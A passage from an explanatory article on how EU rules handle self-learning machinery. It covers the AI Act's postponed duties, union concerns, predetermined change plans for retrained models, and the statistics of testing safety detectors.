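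Some of the gap exists because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in products until 2 August 2028. Those duties would not have applied to machinery before then even if it had stayed in Section A. Workers lose no protection from the move itself if the delegated acts are complete and on time, but if the acts are late, the AI Act's duties will not apply in the meantime. The unions therefore have good reason to demand a timetable.

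Ståhl and Romani give the example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record that would explain why. The machinery regulation will require such records from January 2027, but only if the brake's software counts as self-evolving. The records will also serve only to show conformity when an authority asks, so a driver or safety representative might never see them.

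VDMA, the German machinery association, also had reservations. During negotiations, it said that the move could reduce bureaucracy but that it would rather keep the original rules than accept a "halfway solution".

### Approving changes in advance

If every retrained version needed a new assessment, manufacturers might leave known faults in place to avoid the cost. Assessors could instead approve a range of future changes during the initial certification.

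Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* explains that under the AI Act, changes a provider determined in advance, at the first assessment, don't count as substantial modifications and need no new assessment. EU medical device law has no such exemption. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan that describes the intended changes to a medical device, how the manufacturer will test them, and what risks they carry.

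Delegated acts under the machinery regulation don't have to reflect the AI Act's exemption. But the regulation's own definition of a substantial modification has a similar effect, because it excludes planned changes. A notified body that certified one version of a detector would presumably still want to approve the plan for replacing it.

For a policy outside the safety functions, the plan can set physical bounds. It could allow any new weights as long as the speed limit, maximum load, gripper, reach and safety software stay the same. The machine itself enforces those bounds, so the approval doesn't depend on predicting what the next version will learn.

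For a learned detector inside a safety function, no physical limit can take the place of recognising people, so the bounds have to be test results. These are easier to satisfy by accident. Suppose a version that is too unreliable has a 5% chance of passing the test. If the engineers train 20 such versions and test each one, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require fresh test data for each. It should also compare every version with the one the assessor approved. If each monthly release could miss 10% more people than the last, the miss rate could triple within a year. Separate limits for groups such as people who are crawling would catch regressions that an average hides.

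Physical bounds don't cover harms that occur inside them, such as leaning stacks, so the plan for a policy also needs tests of results, which can be quick. To be 95% confident that fewer than one stack in 100 leans too far, engineers need about 300 good stacks in a row. At seven boxes a stack and 600 boxes an hour, the arm can build them in three and a half hours while people stay out of the cell. A policy that learns on the machine is never released as a fixed version that engineers could test first, so the warehouse would need a permanent check, such as the light beam along the edge of the pallet.
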